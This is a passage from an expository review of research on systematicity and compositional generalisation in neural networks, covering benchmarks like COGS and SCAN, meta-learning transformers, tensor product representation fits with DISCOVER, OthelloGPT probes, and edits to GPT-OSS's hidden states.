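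Most of the 21 kinds are lexical, meaning that they put a known word into a known structure. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) observes that this amounts to filling fixed templates. The three structural kinds require a new structure, and scores on them were at or near zero. For instance, phrases like "the cake on the plate" appear only as objects in training, but the test uses one as a subject, in "The cake on the table burned".

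Kim and Linzen also trained each network five times from different random starting weights. Scores on most kinds of combination varied widely between runs, except where they were close to zero. Chance therefore affected which combinations a network could handle, even when the design and training sentences stayed the same. This matters for Fodor and McLaughlin's demand that a theory explain why systematicity is necessary, because the design and training sentences together did not guarantee it.

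### Training networks to generalise

Lake and Baroni suggested in 2017 that networks might learn to generalise if they were trained on many related tasks. They tried this in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), using a standard transformer with about 1.4 million weights. They trained it on 100,000 episodes, each with its own small invented language. Some words in these languages stand for coloured circles and others for operations on neighbouring words. For example, if "dax" means red and "fep" means "three times", "dax fep" means three red circles. In each episode, the transformer receives some translated examples and has to translate a new instruction. Memorising word meanings doesn't help, because they change between episodes. After training, the weights stay fixed, so the transformer must work out each new language from the examples in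 its input.

Twenty-five people did the same task and gave the correct answer 80.7% of the time. The transformer scored 82.4% when it sampled answers from its predicted probabilities, and 100% when it always gave its most probable answer. A version of the method reached 99.8% on SCAN's "jump" test and 99.1% on the lexical part of COGS, but scored zero on SCAN's longer sequences and on the three structural types of generalization in COGS. Lake and Baroni concluded that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, but that the method works only when a new episode resembles the training episodes.

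Their comparison network, an ordinary transformer without the practice on changing languages, got 94% of the lexical cases in COGS right. Kim and Linzen's best average in 2020 was 35% over all 21 kinds of case, which works out at about 41% on the lexical ones. Transformers can therefore do better on lexical cases than the 2020 scores suggested, even without special training.

Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) tested the 2023 transformer more closely in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*. They found that 179 of the 200 languages used to evaluate it had a set of operations that had already occurred together in training, if the choice of words and colours is ignored. Its good scores could therefore come partly from memorised patterns. On the three worst languages, it scored 41%, 52% and 54%. In one of them, it kept treating the word for "twice" as "three times".

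Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, tested the transformer on 100 other randomly generated instructions in the language that Lake and Baroni had used to compare it with people. The transformer got 51 right under every assignment of words to colours, 24 under some, and 25 under none. For one instruction, its score ranged from 16% to 62% depending on which colour it had to use in a new way. It could learn words for repeating a colour two to eight times, as in its training, but not nine times or once. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new version without any rules of length four, it couldn't reliably learn rules of that length, although its training had included shorter and longer ones.

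These are serious failures of strong systematicity, and they undermine the claim that this transformer generalises as people do. Goodale and Mascarenhas also conclude that current networks with generic architectures do not behave systematically, but tests of one small network cannot establish this. They also cite GPT-4's 58% on Lake and Baroni's task, but that score is from 2023 and is weak evidence about later language models.

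### Scale and coverage

Some of these failures shrink with better training data. When Lake and Baroni added eight longer commands containing "jump" to SCAN's training set, the best network got 38.3% of the other such commands right, and with 32 added it got 88.4%. Kim and Linzen found that increasing the training examples of a key word from one to 100 significantly improved lexical generalisation, while a transformer with five times as many weights did no better than the smaller one.

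More recent experiments on images gave similar results. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that accuracy fell by 27–95% on unseen combinations, and that more data of the same kind was not enough to fix this. Networks improved when the data covered more values of each property or more combinations of them. One experiment kept the dataset the same size, so variety helped independently of quantity. *COGITAO* (2025), which uses visual puzzles, tested a suggestion by Redhardt and colleagues that larger networks generalise better, and found no significant gain between 1 million and 25 million weights. These networks are too small to settle whether size helps at the scale of a large language model.

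Coverage also seems to matter for robots. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), a robot learned a third of the commands its vocabulary allowed and was tested on the rest. Success on untrained commands fell from 85.1% with 17 words to 29% with 11. But the smaller vocabulary also cut the number of training commands from 60 to 16, so this experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from the effect of quantity.

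A network's architecture can also help it handle new combinations. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes tests on more than 5,000 vision networks, in which an architecture designed for this purpose did significantly better than standard ones with few extra weights. The paper also notes that the field has no standard way to measure compositional generalisation, which makes such results hard to compare.

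Vegner and colleagues argue that a systematic learner should need data in proportion to the number of parts, and an unsystematic one in proportion to the number of combinations. Three properties with ten values each give 30 parts and 1,000 combinations, and a fourth property raises these to 40 and 10,000. The SCAN networks fall between the two kinds of learner, since they needed far more than one example of "jump" but didn't have to see every command that contains it. This gradual improvement fits limitivism better than the view that networks acquire exact rules, provided that the relevant limit is the coverage of the training data.

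### What behaviour cannot settle

A network can pass a test of systematicity without having systematic representations. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation, and Vegner and colleagues cite it as showing that simple modelling tricks can produce good scores. They also describe a transformer that Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan. It predicted the next turn very well, but the map implied by its routes included streets that don't exist. When the researchers forced it to take detours, it produced far fewer valid routes.

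Failure on new combinations can be just as misleading as success. *ReCOGS* (2023) shows that networks do much better on new structures when incidental details of the formulas in COGS, such as how their variables are numbered, are changed without changing what the formulas mean. Some networks had therefore failed because of the notation, not the meaning. A network may also represent the relevant parts but not use them. In an experiment by Seijin Kobayashi and colleagues, which Vegner and colleagues review, a probe could recover a task's hidden variables from a transformer's activations, yet the transformer failed on new combinations of them. It succeeded only after the researchers added a second network that received those variables directly.

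It is also hard to know which combinations are new to a large language model. Kim and Linzen know that "hedgehog" is new as an object in COGS because they wrote the training set. The training text of a model trained on much of the internet surely contains the word as both subject and object, and outsiders usually can't search that text for subtler combinations. The model's correct answers may therefore show only weak systematicity. Vegner and colleagues suggest limiting claims of strong behavioural systematicity to networks that researchers train themselves.

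Goodale and Mascarenhas argue that even perfect behaviour on truly new combinations wouldn't settle Fodor and Pylyshyn's question. They imagine minds whose language has just four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A list of the four would produce faultless behaviour but wouldn't explain why every such mind has all four, whereas a grammar that lets a and b fill either position would explain it. Aizawa objected that a grammar can also restrict which names go where. Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that such a restriction makes the grammar more complex, so symbol systems are systematic by default. This is a reason to prefer the simpler grammar as a theory, but not evidence that learning or evolution would produce it.

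### Structured representations without generalisation

McCoy and colleagues find that tensor products closely approximate the hidden states of many networks, including for pairs of words and positions that the researchers left out when fitting the approximation. This raises the converse puzzle of why the networks trained on COGS so often got "hedgehog as object" wrong, if networks build it from a vector for hedgehogs and a vector for objects.

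One possible answer is that a network develops structured representations only for the combinations it meets in training, as their word2vec example illustrates. If the training text never contained "queen", word2vec's table would have no vector for it, leaving a gap in the pattern where the new combination should go.

Lake and Baroni's first SCAN experiments contain something close to a real case. They measured how similar the network's hidden states were for different commands, on a scale where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. The nearest neighbour of "run" was "look", at 0.73. When "jump" had appeared only on its own in training, its nearest neighbour was "run", at 0.15. When training also included longer commands with "jump", its vector lay close to those of the other verbs, as that of "run" did. In the first case, "jump" made up about a tenth of the training trials, so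 the network did not lack practice with the word. But translating one word into one action doesn't require a vector like those of the other verbs, so the network could learn its training examples of "jump" without one.

McCoy and colleagues leave open whether the same explanation holds for networks that do more than look up vectors in a table. Transformers look up the first vector for each token, as word2vec does, but compute all the later ones. Their later layers could therefore have a general way of binding words to positions that still fails on a new word, if training has not given that word a starting vector those layers can use.

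## Evidence from small trained networks

One can test whether a network stores structures as tensor products by replacing the network's own vector with a constructed tensor product and checking whether the output stays correct. Thomas McCoy and three colleagues introduced this method, called DISCOVER, in 2019 and used it mostly on recurrent networks. In 2020, Paul Soulos and colleagues applied it to a recurrent network that carries out SCAN commands and added a way to edit one constituent at a time. In 2026, McCoy and colleagues extended both techniques to other architectures.

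### How DISCOVER works

Their running example is a network that reverses lists of letters, so that Q M Z becomes Z M Q. An encoder reads the letters one at a time and ends up with a vector of 64 numbers. A decoder receives only this vector and writes out the reversed list. The trained network gets every test list right, so the vector must somehow record which letters occur and in what order. DISCOVER tests a guess about how it does so:

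1. Choose fillers and roles. Here the fillers are the letters, and the roles might be positions counted from the start of the list.
2. Freeze the network and record the encoder's vectors for many lists.
3. Fit a TPR to these vectors. This means adjusting a vector for each letter, a vector for each role, and the transformation that turns the table of products into 64 numbers, until the results are as close as possible to the encoder's vectors.
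4. Feed the fitted vectors for new lists to the network's own decoder, which has had no training on them, and count how often it writes the whole list correctly.

The fit can easily fail, because a TPR is much more constrained than the encoder it replaces. Write v(QMZ) for the vector of the list Q M Z. If the roles are positions counted from the start, the vectors must satisfy

v(QMZ) − v(QS) + v(VS) = v(VMZ)

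because the subtraction takes Q out of first place and the addition puts V there. If the roles count from the end, the equation no longer follows, since Q is third from the end in Q M Z but second from the end in Q S. Each choice of roles therefore makes its own predictions about how thousands of vectors are related.

A good fit describes only the finished vector. McCoy and colleagues do not claim that the encoder multiplies letter vectors by role vectors, and they compare their aim to describing a complete feather without studying how feathers grow.

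### Letter lists

McCoy and colleagues trained networks to copy, reverse, or interleave lists of one to six letters. Interleaving takes letters alternately from the two ends, so Q M Z V R becomes Q R M V Z. For each task, they trained ten networks of each of four kinds, starting from different random weights. One kind processes the whole list at once, one is recurrent, and one is a standard transformer. The standard transformer produces a vector for every letter, and each vector may need to hold only one letter and its position. They therefore included a fourth kind, a "bottleneck" transformer, whose decoder can use only the vector at the first letter, so that vector has to hold the entire list.

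They fitted each of the 120 networks with five different sets of roles. For the list Q M Z C, these are:

| Roles | Q | M | Z | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | first | second | third | fourth |
| Right-to-left | fourth from end | third from end | second from end | last |
| Bidirectional | first, and fourth from end | second, and third from end | third, and second from end | fourth, and last |
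| Neighbours ("Wickelroles") | between the start and M | between Q and Z | between M and C | between Z and the end |
| Bag of letters | present | present | present | present |

With bidirectional roles, the decoders did almost as well on the fitted vectors as on the real ones. Among the ten recurrent networks that reverse lists, the lowest score was 99.98%. The average score was above 99% for every combination of network and task except bottleneck transformers that reverse lists, which averaged 97.3%. The bag of letters, which has no structure, did badly on all three tasks.

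Left-to-right roles tend to fit the copying networks better, and right-to-left roles the reversing networks, while neither fits most of the interleaving networks well. Bidirectional roles include both kinds of counting, so they are bound to fit at least as well as either, and they would fit even a network that counts only from the start. Their success therefore shows that the vectors have the form of a TPR, but not that the networks count from both ends.

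The neighbour roles did worse than the bidirectional ones in every case, although there are far more of them. Each side of a letter can have any of 26 letters or the edge of the list, which makes 27 × 27 = 729 neighbour roles. Lists of up to six letters have only 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21 bidirectional roles. The neighbour roles probably did worse because M between Q and Z has the same role, and so adds the same amount to the total, whether it comes second or fifth. Those two cases have to differ for a decoder to write M in the right place.

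McCoy and colleagues conclude that DISCOVER does not succeed merely by having many parameters to adjust. The comparison is not perfectly clean, because every role vector had 20 dimensions, which is nearly enough to keep 21 roles independent but forces 729 roles to overlap heavily. Left-to-right and right-to-left roles provide a fairer test because they have equal numbers of parameters, and their scores still often differ widely.

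McCoy and colleagues also tested whether networks encode order when their task doesn't require it. They trained networks to sort lists alphabetically, and the bag of letters now fitted all four kinds of network reasonably well. Some other set of roles always fitted better, however, and for most kinds of network bidirectional roles fitted better than the bag, so the vectors kept some trace of the original order. No set of roles fitted the standard transformers closely. The best one, which used each letter's alphabetical rank, averaged 87.1%. The networks' code may be only roughly a TPR, or the researchers may not have found the right roles.

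### Editing and extending the fitted codes

A decoder might accept a fitted vector as a whole without treating its parts separately. McCoy and colleagues test this with the editing technique from 2020. For a network that reverses lists, they take the network's own vector for W X C, subtract the fitted vector for C in third place, and add the one for D in third place. The decoder should then write D X W instead of C X W. Such edits worked almost every time in the three kinds of network that encode a list as one vector, even though each edit changes the whole vector. An eliminativist would have expected an edit to one supposed constituent to disturb the others.

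Most of these networks build their vectors for different pairs of letter and position from shared parts, rather than using an unrelated vector for each pair. When McCoy and colleagues left some pairs out of the fit, the fitted TPR still usually gave the right vectors for lists that contained several of them. It scored well above the guessing baseline in every setting except standard transformers trained to interleave, though results in some settings varied a lot between runs.

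This partly meets Fodor and McLaughlin's demand for an explanation of why systematicity is necessary. Training produced tensor products from many starting points, although nobody built them into the networks. The codes also work with fewer dimensions than there are pairs to represent. Six positions and 26 letters make 156 pairs, so their vectors must overlap in a 64-dimensional space.

Some of the older questions remain open. The 50,000 training lists almost certainly included every letter in every position, so the networks' success on new lists shows only weak systematicity in Hadley's sense. The tasks also require the decoder to produce each letter separately, so they cannot test Lormand's claim that a network must unpack a compact code before reasoning with it. A score of 99.98% does not mean that the code is exactly a TPR, since a decoder can produce the right letters despite small errors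 in a vector.

### The Othello board

Board games have a richer structure that is still fully known. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained OthelloGPT, an eight-layer transformer, to predict legal moves from the records of 20 million games, which contain no description of the board. Lee and colleagues replaced the 192 linear probe directions for this model with a TPR probe 57.5% as large. They call the three possible states of a square its colours, although one of those states is empty.

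Lee and colleagues compared the two kinds of probe by multiplying out the TPR probe's square and colour vectors to get a direction for each square-colour pair. With 64 numbers per square, these directions match those of the separately trained linear probes almost perfectly. But each of the 64 squares can then have its own dimension, so the TPR probe does little more than rewrite the linear probes in another form. It is more interesting that the directions still match closely with 56 numbers per square, when the squares have to share dimensions.

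They also checked whether any compression method would do as well. A standard method that keeps only the main directions of variation among the linear probes reached 85% accuracy with as many parameters as the TPR probe, and needed 50% more parameters to reach 99%. The TPR probe had an advantage, though, because it was trained for accuracy, while the standard method tries to preserve the linear probes' weights.

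One of their control experiments weakens the case further. They built an artificial code in which each pair of square and colour has its own random vector, and represented each board as the sum of its 64 vectors. A TPR probe trained on this code also reached 99% accuracy, so a probe can score highly even when the code has no shared structure.

The best evidence for shared structure in OthelloGPT is how the probe's vectors for the squares are arranged. About 60% of the squares with the most similar vectors are next to each other on the board, a much higher share than in the random code. The distance between two squares in rows and columns accounts for 54% of the variation in their vectors' similarity, compared with 24% for the random code.

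Lee and colleagues then tested whether OthelloGPT uses this information. They picked an occupied square, calculated how the product of square and colour vectors would change if the piece switched sides or disappeared, and made the corresponding change to the hidden state at every layer. In 1,000 test positions, the model predicted the legal moves for the altered board with almost no errors, even after changes to several squares at once. They tried a range of edit strengths for each position, which probably makes the results look better. Edits with ordinary linear probes also left almost no errors. The experiment therefore shows that these directions affect the predicted moves, but it gives no reason to think that the model builds them from square and colour vectors, and Lee and colleagues do not claim that it does.

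A network can also produce an orderly code for the board through disorderly processing. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis which found that OthelloGPT updates its representation of the board with a large collection of narrow rules. For example, if A4 was the last move and there are pieces on B4 and C4, one rule assigns B4, C4 and D4 to the opponent. A human player would use one general rule about captured lines for the whole board.

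### The same picture from disordered parts

Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that a network trained for one fixed objective tends to develop this kind of disorder, which they call a fractured entangled representation. A representation is fractured if separate mechanisms handle a single regularity, and entangled if properties that should be independent affect one another. In the ideal alternative, a unified factored representation, the network encodes each regularity once and keeps independent properties separate.

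*Learning the identity* (2026) gives a general reason why a network with correct outputs can still have a disordered internal code. If one part of a network computes a hidden state and the rest turns it into an output, any reversible scrambling of the hidden state leaves the outputs unchanged as long as the rest of the network undoes it. DISCOVER can allow for scrambling that only stretches or rotates the vectors, but more complicated scrambling could leave a code that no simple TPR fits. Still, the paper finds that in simple networks training favours characteristic solutions, whatever the starting weights, so the possible codes are not equally likely.

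Kumar and colleagues compared networks that have the same outputs, using pictures from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. A small network draws each image by computing each pixel's colour from its coordinates and its distance from the centre. Users picked their favourites from 15 images at a time, and an evolutionary algorithm produced variations of the networks behind them, sometimes adding units. Because the only input is a position, a picture of a hidden unit's activation at every pixel shows everything the unit does.

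The researchers converted the evolved networks for pictures of a skull, a butterfly and an apple into ordinary layered networks that compute the same thing. They then randomized the weights and trained the networks to reproduce the pictures, using gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting all the weights in small steps to reduce the error.

The trained and evolved networks produce skulls that look the same, but their hidden units differ. In the evolved network, symmetrical patterns appear early and persist, and some units correspond to features such as the eyes or mouth. In the trained network, the two halves of the skull become symmetrical only at the output, after 12 layers of irregular patches. Changing one weight in the evolved skull network opens and closes the mouth, and changing one in the evolved apple network swings the stem. In the trained skull network, changing a weight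 just distorts the picture. In Davies's terms, only the evolved network has a common cause for the two sides of the skull.

A feature can be a direction that doesn't line up with any unit, so the trained network might be orderly in other coordinates. Kumar and colleagues responded to this objection by redrawing the hidden states along their main directions of variation, and by changing many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disordered, while the evolved skull still varied in meaningful ways. They also found the same disorder in networks with a more standard type of unit.

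A more serious limitation is that the trained network did not need to use the symmetry. It learned one picture and its training included every pixel, so it never had to generalise. The evolved networks, by contrast, came from a long process in which people kept choosing images that led to interesting variations. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that training on many skulls might produce a unified representation, but leave this experiment to future work. They also stress that other uses of gradient descent may avoid the problem.

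Later work by some of the same researchers supports this last point. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to compress the first network's activations, and rewarded the first when its activations compressed well. This gave a network that draws the butterfly visibly more regular hidden units. With the best version of the method, a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic could solve new problems after about a twelfth as many training steps.

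Orderly and disorderly networks can also behave differently once training continues. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, built networks by hand that compute the absolute value of a number using the symmetry between positive and negative inputs. They compared these with networks that had learned the same function by gradient descent. They then trained both kinds further on positive inputs only, alternating many times between a new slope and the original one. The hand-built networks stayed much more accurate on negative inputs. This is partly by design, since one weight can set the slope on both sides, and the advantage can disappear if the new slope is too different. But the experiment confirms that two networks can agree on every input of interest and still learn differently afterwards.

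### From small networks to language models

The results from the letter networks and the skull network are compatible because the two tasks allowed different solutions. There are about 321 million possible lists of one to six letters, so a network trained on 50,000 of them can't succeed by memorising lists. The skull network could succeed by treating each region of the picture separately. The studies also examine different things. DISCOVER examines the vector that the encoder passes on, whereas Kumar and colleagues examine every unit and weight in their network. An encoder could produce a clearly structured vector through disorganised computation, as OthelloGPT seems to do when it represents the board.

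Together, the experiments show that ordinary training can produce structured codes that nobody designed, and that a network can produce the correct output for every input without having a unified mechanism. They do not show how common either outcome is in language models. Language models are trained on far more sentences than they could memorise, which should favour shared structure for common patterns. Kumar and colleagues expect fractures mainly where training data are sparse.

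Kumar and colleagues have little evidence from language models. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but failed all three when the same numbers applied to chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. As they note, it may have acquired one general way of adding, or it may have separate mechanisms that cover more cases, but we can't tell which from its answers alone.

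Small tasks also make the roles easier to guess. A list has a few obvious ways to number its positions, and an Othello board has 64 named squares. But a word in a sentence has a position, a grammatical function, and relations to words in earlier sentences, and a model may encode all of these in the same vector. Even for sorting short lists, the roles that the researchers tried left about an eighth of the standard transformers' outputs wrong. Tensor products are a reasonable hypothesis about language models because they succeeded in small networks, but researchers still have to work out and test the roles for language models.

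## Evidence from replacing and editing language models' vectors

The letter networks encoded a whole list in one vector, but a language model has a vector for every token at every layer. To test for tensor products, McCoy and colleagues therefore had to choose which vector might represent a whole sentence, and they started with the one at the full stop. In the models they studied, a token's vector can depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the vector at the full stop is the first that can contain information about the whole sentence.

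### What a full stop's vector contains

They studied seven models with public weights: GPT-2-XL, Pythia-12b, Llama-3.1-8b, OLMo-2-13B, Qwen3-14b, Gemma-3-27b and GPT-OSS-20b. They recorded the full stop's vector at five layers of each model, after three kinds of text. The first was a list of three to five nouns, such as "lion, trouble, kindness". The second was a simple sentence like "The spy helped the poet", built from 80 occupations and 16 verbs. The third was a sentence with a more varied structure, which might contain a relative clause, a passive, or a second clause beginning with "after".

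To check that these vectors held the text, McCoy and colleagues trained a separate transformer, which they call a period-unpacking model, to write out the text from the full stop's vector alone. This model got every simple sentence right, and usually more than 85% of the lists and more than half of the complex sentences. An answer counted only if every word was correct and in the right place.

They then used DISCOVER to fit a TPR to the full stops' vectors, and gave the fitted vectors to the decoder, which had trained only on real vectors. With roles for subject, verb and object, the decoder again got every simple sentence right. For the lists, bidirectional roles, which count a word's position from both ends, worked about as well as the real vectors. Roles that identify each noun by the noun before it did much worse, even though there are 301 of them and only 12 bidirectional roles.

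Grammatical and linear positions coincide in the simple sentences, because the subject is always the second word, but not in the complex ones. McCoy and colleagues compared bidirectional roles with syntactic roles, which give a word's place in the sentence's grammar, such as "adjective describing the subject of the main verb". The bidirectional roles fitted substantially better in all seven models.

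The decoder's task could have caused this, since writing out words in order might favour a code based on order. McCoy and colleagues therefore trained new decoders to write out a grammatical analysis of the sentence instead, but bidirectional roles still fitted best. They conclude that the full stop's vector mainly records word order and that the new decoders learned to work out the grammar from it. This is plausible because all the sentences came from a small set of templates. Language models may still represent grammar in the vectors of other tokens.

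This result is more positive than that of McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2019), who concluded in *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* that existing ways of training networks to represent sentences might not be enough to produce robust structure. Training to predict the next token, at a much larger scale, does seem to produce it. But the full-stop experiment has a serious gap because its decoder is a new network. The decoder's success shows that the structure can be decoded, but not whether the language model ever uses it.

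### Replacing a model's own input vectors

To close this gap, McCoy and colleagues removed the separate decoder and had a language model use the fitted vectors directly. They tested GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on six tasks that a short symbolic program could solve perfectly.

| Task | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 7 + −6 × 3 | −11 |
| Syllogisms | No polite agents are painters. All gamblers are painters. | No gamblers are polite agents. |
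| Code execution | Apply a function that puts Q at the front of a list to S, M, V | Q, S, M, V |
| Passive | The spy helped the poet. | The poet was helped by the spy. |
| Present tense | The economists stopped the tourists. | The economists stop the tourists. |
| Question | The professor would visit the musician. | Would the professor visit the musician? |

The real prompts were harder than some of these examples. Each code prompt defined two functions and two lists, so the model had to track which name belonged to which. Many of the sentences had relative clauses and prepositional phrases. GPT-OSS solved 76% of the syllogisms, 94% of the passives and over 96% of the prompts in each of the other tasks.

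The researchers replaced the input tokens' vectors at all 25 layers with vectors calculated from a fitted TPR. They kept the original vectors for the instructions and worked examples because these were identical in every prompt. GPT-OSS then wrote its answer using the calculated vectors.

As with the letter lists, the result depends on the choice of roles. McCoy and colleagues asked whether each token's vector represents only that token or earlier ones as well, and whether the roles can be general positions or must be specific to the task, such as "second letter in the list called x".

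In all six tasks, the best roles were specific to the task and let each vector include every earlier token. Each role combined the earlier token's position with the current token's. In "The tall poet helped the spy", for example, "tall" describes the poet, not the spy, so it probably affects their vectors differently. The scheme allows for this by giving "tall" one role in the vector for "poet" and another in the vector for "spy".

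With these roles, GPT-OSS was almost as accurate as with its own vectors. The largest drop in accuracy was in arithmetic, at 2.36 percentage points averaged over five separate fits. Roles based on word order were almost as accurate in the three language tasks. The best scheme also had the most roles in five of the six tasks, which might have helped it, but for syllogisms it was more accurate than word order with fewer roles (1,772 against 1,956).

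Each term in the formula depends on one token and its role. For 7 + −6 × 3, the formula has a term for the 6 and a term for the 3, but none for their product, so GPT-OSS must still work out the answer from the vectors it receives. The experiment shows that a sum of such terms describes the problem well enough for the model to solve it.

### Editing one part of a structure

McCoy and colleagues tested whether GPT-OSS responds to the separate parts of a structure by editing the model's own vectors. As with the letter networks, they subtracted the term for one filler-role pair and added the term for another.

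Suppose GPT-OSS has to put "The economists stopped the polite tourists" into the present tense. To move "polite" from the object to the subject, the researchers change a hidden state h to

h − W(polite ⊗ object adjective) + W(polite ⊗ subject adjective)

where W is the TPR's fitted matrix. If the edit works, the model writes "The polite economists stop the tourists", although the text of the prompt is unchanged. Edits that moved an adjective like this succeeded 98% of the time. The success rate was 96% for moving a relative clause and 89% for moving a prepositional phrase, each of which involves several words. The edits can't work by changing built-in position labels, because GPT-OSS doesn't add any to its hidden states. It uses position only when its attention heads compare tokens.

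The formula above is simplified, because the best roles also include the position of the token whose vector contains the word. To turn "spy" into "astronaut" in "The spy helped the poet", the researchers have to edit the vectors for "spy", "helped", the second "the", "poet" and the full stop, using a slightly different role for each vector. They repeat this at every layer.

Other edits changed calculations and programs. Replacing 3 with 8 in −2 + 3 × −4 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and such edits worked 98% of the time. In the code task, the researchers could change which function the program called (95% success), change which list it applied the function to (96%), and move a letter from one list to the other (95%). Across 31 kinds of edit, each tried 100 times, the average success rate was 90.3%.

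These results count against the eliminativist prediction that editing a supposed constituent will have scattered effects. A successful edit changes one word or one relation and leaves the rest of a fairly complicated answer correct. The calculated terms must therefore be close to something the model uses, although successful interventions can be misleading.

### Why changing a word is easier than moving it

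McCoy and colleagues repeated the edits but changed only the word's own vectors, not the traces of it in other tokens' vectors. Replacing one word with another still worked almost as well, but moving a word to a different role worked much less often. They infer that GPT-OSS stores a word's identity mainly in that word's own vectors but spreads information about structure over many tokens.

One simple explanation for this difference is that when the model writes out "astronaut", its attention heads can copy the word from the vector where "spy" used to be, so changing that vector is enough. But whether "polite" is part of the subject depends on its relation to other words. If the researchers edit only the vector for "polite", the vector for "tourists" still includes an adjective that describes them and the vector for "economists" still has none, so the model receives conflicting information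 about who is polite.

Edits that move a word might also work by changing only its position in the sentence. McCoy and colleagues tested this with pairs of edits that change the word order in the same way but the grammar in different ways. For example, one edit moves "popular" from the tutor to the librarian in "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian", and another does the same in "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian". Both edits move "popular" from fifth word to eighth, but the librarian is the object in the first sentence and part of a phrase that describes the object in the second.

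If the edits affected only word order, the vectors for one sentence's edit would work just as well on the other sentence. With sentences like these they did not. The right edit succeeded at least 94% of the time, and the other sentence's edit at most 7%. With relative clauses, the right edit succeeded at least 98% of the time, but the other sentence's edit also succeeded in up to 61% of cases. GPT-OSS therefore represents grammatical structure, though its code for relative clauses seems to mix structure with word order.

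### Pairs left out of the fit

Neither the replacements nor the edits show that GPT-OSS represents "scientist" in the same way in every role. A network with unrelated vectors for scientist-as-subject and scientist-as-object could pass both tests, because a TPR with enough dimensions can reproduce any list of such vectors.

McCoy and colleagues therefore repeated their test with withheld pairs. They fitted the TPR to sentences in which "scientist" is never the subject, then used the TPR to calculate vectors for sentences in which "scientist" is the subject. This can work reliably only if scientist-as-subject shares its parts with pairs included in the fit.

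The baseline is again guessing the order of the n unfamiliar words, which has a 1/n! chance of success. For a list of five nouns, all in unfamiliar positions, this is 1 in 120. The researchers withheld ten nouns from each position for the final test. They also used rigid templates, because a noun withheld only as a subject might otherwise appear at the same place in the word order in another role, which would reveal part of the answer.

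The fitted TPRs did much better than the guesser on the full-stop vectors of all seven models, except at the first layer, where some scored no better than chance. This would make sense if the full stop has not yet gathered information from the rest of the sentence at that layer. On GPT-OSS's own input vectors, the fitted TPRs clearly beat the guesser in five of the six tasks. In preliminary tests with two unfamiliar pairs, the model answered correctly 94% of the time for syllogisms and almost always for code and the language tasks.

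The exception was arithmetic, where the corresponding figure was 43%. Someone guessing the order of the two numbers would be right half the time, and would get the right answer more often than that, because swapping the numbers in a multiplication doesn't change the result. McCoy and colleagues allow that noise can cause such a shortfall. GPT-OSS may also represent the same digit differently at different places in an expression. The edits to arithmetic problems still worked 98% of the time, so it is possible to control a model's answers precisely without finding shared structure.

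The test also depends on how the researchers fit the TPR. They added a penalty that favours leaving dimensions unused, which raised the success rate for full stops with five unfamiliar pairs from 0% to between 86% and 90% in all three models they checked. The penalty prevents the fit from matching the data by treating every pair as unrelated. The unpenalised fit could do this because it had 300 dimensions for 300 nouns and more than enough for the roles.

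The penalty doesn't seem to create the structure that the test finds. It affects only the fit and can't change the language model's vectors for unfamiliar pairs, which the fitted TPR has to predict. The fitted TPR also failed on unfamiliar pairs, as it should, in the network that McCoy and colleagues had built without shared structure.

This is the study's best evidence that the vectors are more than sets of features, since it shows that most of the vectors have related parts for the same word in different roles. But it provides little evidence about behavioural systematicity, because the language models had surely been trained on many sentences about scientists in both roles.

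### Whether the symbols are only approximate

McCoy and colleagues argue that their results support limitivism, the view that networks are only approximately symbolic. Their most interesting evidence comes from the full stops of complex sentences. The decoder reconstructed 71% of the sentences from the real vectors in GPT-OSS's middle layer but 96% from the fitted vectors, although it had trained only on real ones.

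The decoder makes fewer mistakes with the fitted TPR than with the original vectors, even though the TPR only approximates them. According to McCoy and colleagues, this is because the original vectors follow the structure of a TPR imperfectly. The decoder learns to rely on that structure because it is the best guide to the sentence, but the imperfections often cause errors. The fitted TPR has the same structure without the imperfections.

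The explanation is reasonable, but the TPR also has an unfair advantage. It receives the exact words and their positions, while the model's vector at the full stop can only include what was carried over from earlier tokens. If GPT-OSS has lost some of the words by then, or represents them only weakly, the TPR restores them in full. Its vectors would then be better because they contain more information, even if everything the model kept was perfectly symbolic. An implementationalist could accept this result, since Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed for limits on memory.

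What McCoy and colleagues treat as imperfections may also be useful information. The full stop's vector has to help the model predict what comes next, so it might represent the topic, or how surprising it is that a sailor hired a photographer. A sum of terms for single words in their positions leaves out most of this, and a decoder that only has to recover the words doesn't benefit from it. The model's code could therefore be an exact TPR with other information added. A larger decoder, or one with more training, might learn to ignore the additions, which would shrink the gap between 71% and 96% without any change to the language model.

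To support limitivism over these alternatives, researchers would need to show that the errors depend on a specified limit, such as vector length if crosstalk causes the errors. The seven models' vectors contain between 1,600 and 5,376 numbers, but the models also differ in training and design, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of length.

McCoy and colleagues also cite the edits that failed, which were about one in ten. This evidence is weaker, because an edit could also fail in an exact symbol system if the roles were slightly wrong.

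The departures from exact symbols may be an advantage. *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, a blog post that defends the connectionist view, argues that people learn to manipulate symbols only with effort, and that neural networks succeed because they are flexible enough to learn irregular patterns as well as regular ones. McCoy and colleagues similarly consider whether the departures let a network combine rules with the fuzzier statistical knowledge that ordinary language requires. Their experiments don't test this, because all six tasks follow exact rules.

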